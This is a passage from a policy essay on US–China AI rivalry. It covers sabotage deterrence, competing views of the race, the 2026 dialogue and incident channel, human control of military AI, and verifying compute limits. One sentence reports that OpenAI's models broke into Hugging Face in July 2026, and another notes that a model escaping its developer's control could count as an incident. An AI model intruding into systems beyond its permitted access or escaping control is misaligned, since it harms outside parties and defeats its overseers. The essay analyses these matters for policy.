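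Attribution is hard for both sides. Training runs often fail on their own, so the target of a covert attack could mistake it for an ordinary failure, and the attack would then have no deterrent effect. An accident could also be mistaken for an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was an American company and OpenAI could explain what had happened. If the same models had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had little reason to believe such an explanation. CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, similarly warned that rivals could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

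The two sides must also be able to stop once sabotage begins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises what may be the most serious objection, that cyberattacks and other covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves security. The threat would then depend on missiles, and a government would have to risk war with a nuclear power over a computer program whose abilities it could only guess at.

A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat would have to be. A project's chance of avoiding successful sabotage is

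1 − (chance of detection × chance that sabotage works).

If a rival had a 70 percent chance of detecting a project and a 60 percent chance of then sabotaging it successfully (both values are invented), the project would have a 58 percent chance of escaping sabotage (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58). A leader who expected permanent dominance might well accept those odds. Hendrycks and his co-authors base their case on the size of the prize, but a larger prize also makes the threat of sabotage less likely to deter.

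The historical examples offer little evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and the Stuxnet cyberattack only delayed Iran's programme. None of the three targeted governments gave up its programme for fear of sabotage or could threaten equal sabotage in return.

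In an August 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that intelligence services would probably notice a large project because they can watch researchers and their communications as well as buildings. This argument is persuasive, given how few companies matter and how many people work at each. They also argued that deterrence is better than an open race or an unenforceable treaty. That gives governments a reason to try to make deterrence work, but it doesn't show that deterrence already exists. No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, or to have abandoned its own for fear of sabotage.

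### One race, a long contest or several

Analysts disagree about what the competition is, and their advice depends on the answer.

| View | Who holds it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A race with a decisive winner | The US–China commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project; Späth, for the United States and China | Rivals keep catching up within months, and leads bring no lasting power |
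| A long contest over adoption | Chan | A small technical lead brings a military advantage that wide adoption cannot offset |
| Several separate contests | Späth, for other states; the economist Diane Coyle | Smaller states lose access to good models or have to join one camp |

Späth combines two of these views. He thinks the United States and China are in a race in which the first to finish wins, while other states need only models that are good enough. They can get these because open models catch up with the leading ones within months.

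The two halves of his account do not fit together well. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so the rubber band that helps Austria also keeps China close to the United States. To win decisively, one country would have to pull away from the others, perhaps through the recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. That has not happened so far, and the past two years look more like a long contest than a race with a finish line. They would be a poor guide to the future if AI research became fully automatic.

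Coyle argues that the countries between the two leaders can avoid joining either camp. Al Majalla draws two contrasting historical comparisons. Britain, France and others built their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War without ending the superpowers' dominance. Before 1914, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships while several other powers remained influential.

The evidence on access is mixed. The United States briefly cut foreigners off from two leading models in June 2026, and Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese models. Lasting restrictions by both countries would weaken Coyle's and Späth's views more than any gap in test scores would, though they would do less harm to states that had already copied the weights of an open model.

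### The talks of 2026

The two governments began to discuss these dangers again in 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that they had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start another, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China committed in writing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

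Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system might cover a model that escapes its developer's control, but it is less clear that either side would report a break-in by its own spies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

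A communication channel between governments helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter more in an emergency than a separate line for AI.

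Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions.

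The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described the agreement on CNBC the next day. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version is narrower, since it would let a general approve an offensive and then leave drones to choose thousands of targets by themselves.

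| Item | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements, September | Joint commitment |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September | Joint commitment; "incident" undefined |
| AI always under human control | China's written account, November | Xi's stated position |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's television interview, November | One official's account |

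Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how such a rule would work. A more precise precedent dates from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers many more decisions but has less to support it.

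Even a clear rule would be hard to follow in battle. Ukraine says that a person confirms every drone strike, but Späth expects this practice to end because confirmation takes time and jamming can make it impossible. A person who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day may also have no time to judge any of them properly.

The dialogue is more likely to produce useful results on narrow technical questions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a shared understanding of the risks and ways to reduce them, and discussing red lines only once there is more trust. It also recommends keeping export controls out of the talks, which seems wise, though the timing of the November chip rule suggests that officials will find the subjects hard to separate.

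### What computing sites could verify

If the two countries ever agreed to limit AI training, large data centres would be the easiest thing to inspect, since satellites can spot them and only a few factories make their chips. A government could declare its sites, and inspectors could count the chips at each one and compare the number with the site's power supply.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips were being used for, which counting them would not show. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was training. The developer would give inspectors a log of the whole run, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the stored records. This could catch a developer who lied about the size of a run. It would require special software on the chips and a way for inspectors to work without learning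 the developer's methods.

How well these measures work depends on how high the limit is set. Five thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under ten months and would draw about 7 megawatts, a sixth of what the LineShine supercomputer uses. A state could hide that many chips in an ordinary industrial building. A run 100 times as large would be very hard to hide, because it would need more than 500 megawatts and about 400,000 H100s running for a year.

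A fixed limit would also weaken with time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, a developer could match the results of a run of 10^26 operations with about 3 × 10^24 two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make cheating easier. A state could also hide smuggled chips in undeclared buildings. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, smugglers have already brought China enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations.

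Inspections of computing sites would reveal nothing about some of the most important military uses, because a finished model fits on a few servers and a drone carries its own small computer. To check that a person approves each strike, inspectors would have to see military software and its records, which neither country is likely to show the other.

Openness about data centres also carries a risk, because an inspector who learns where a rival's chips are and how they are powered and connected has learned how to disable them. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) see this as partly an advantage, since the threat of sabotage depends on such knowledge, but a government that fears an attack would see it as a reason to keep inspectors out.
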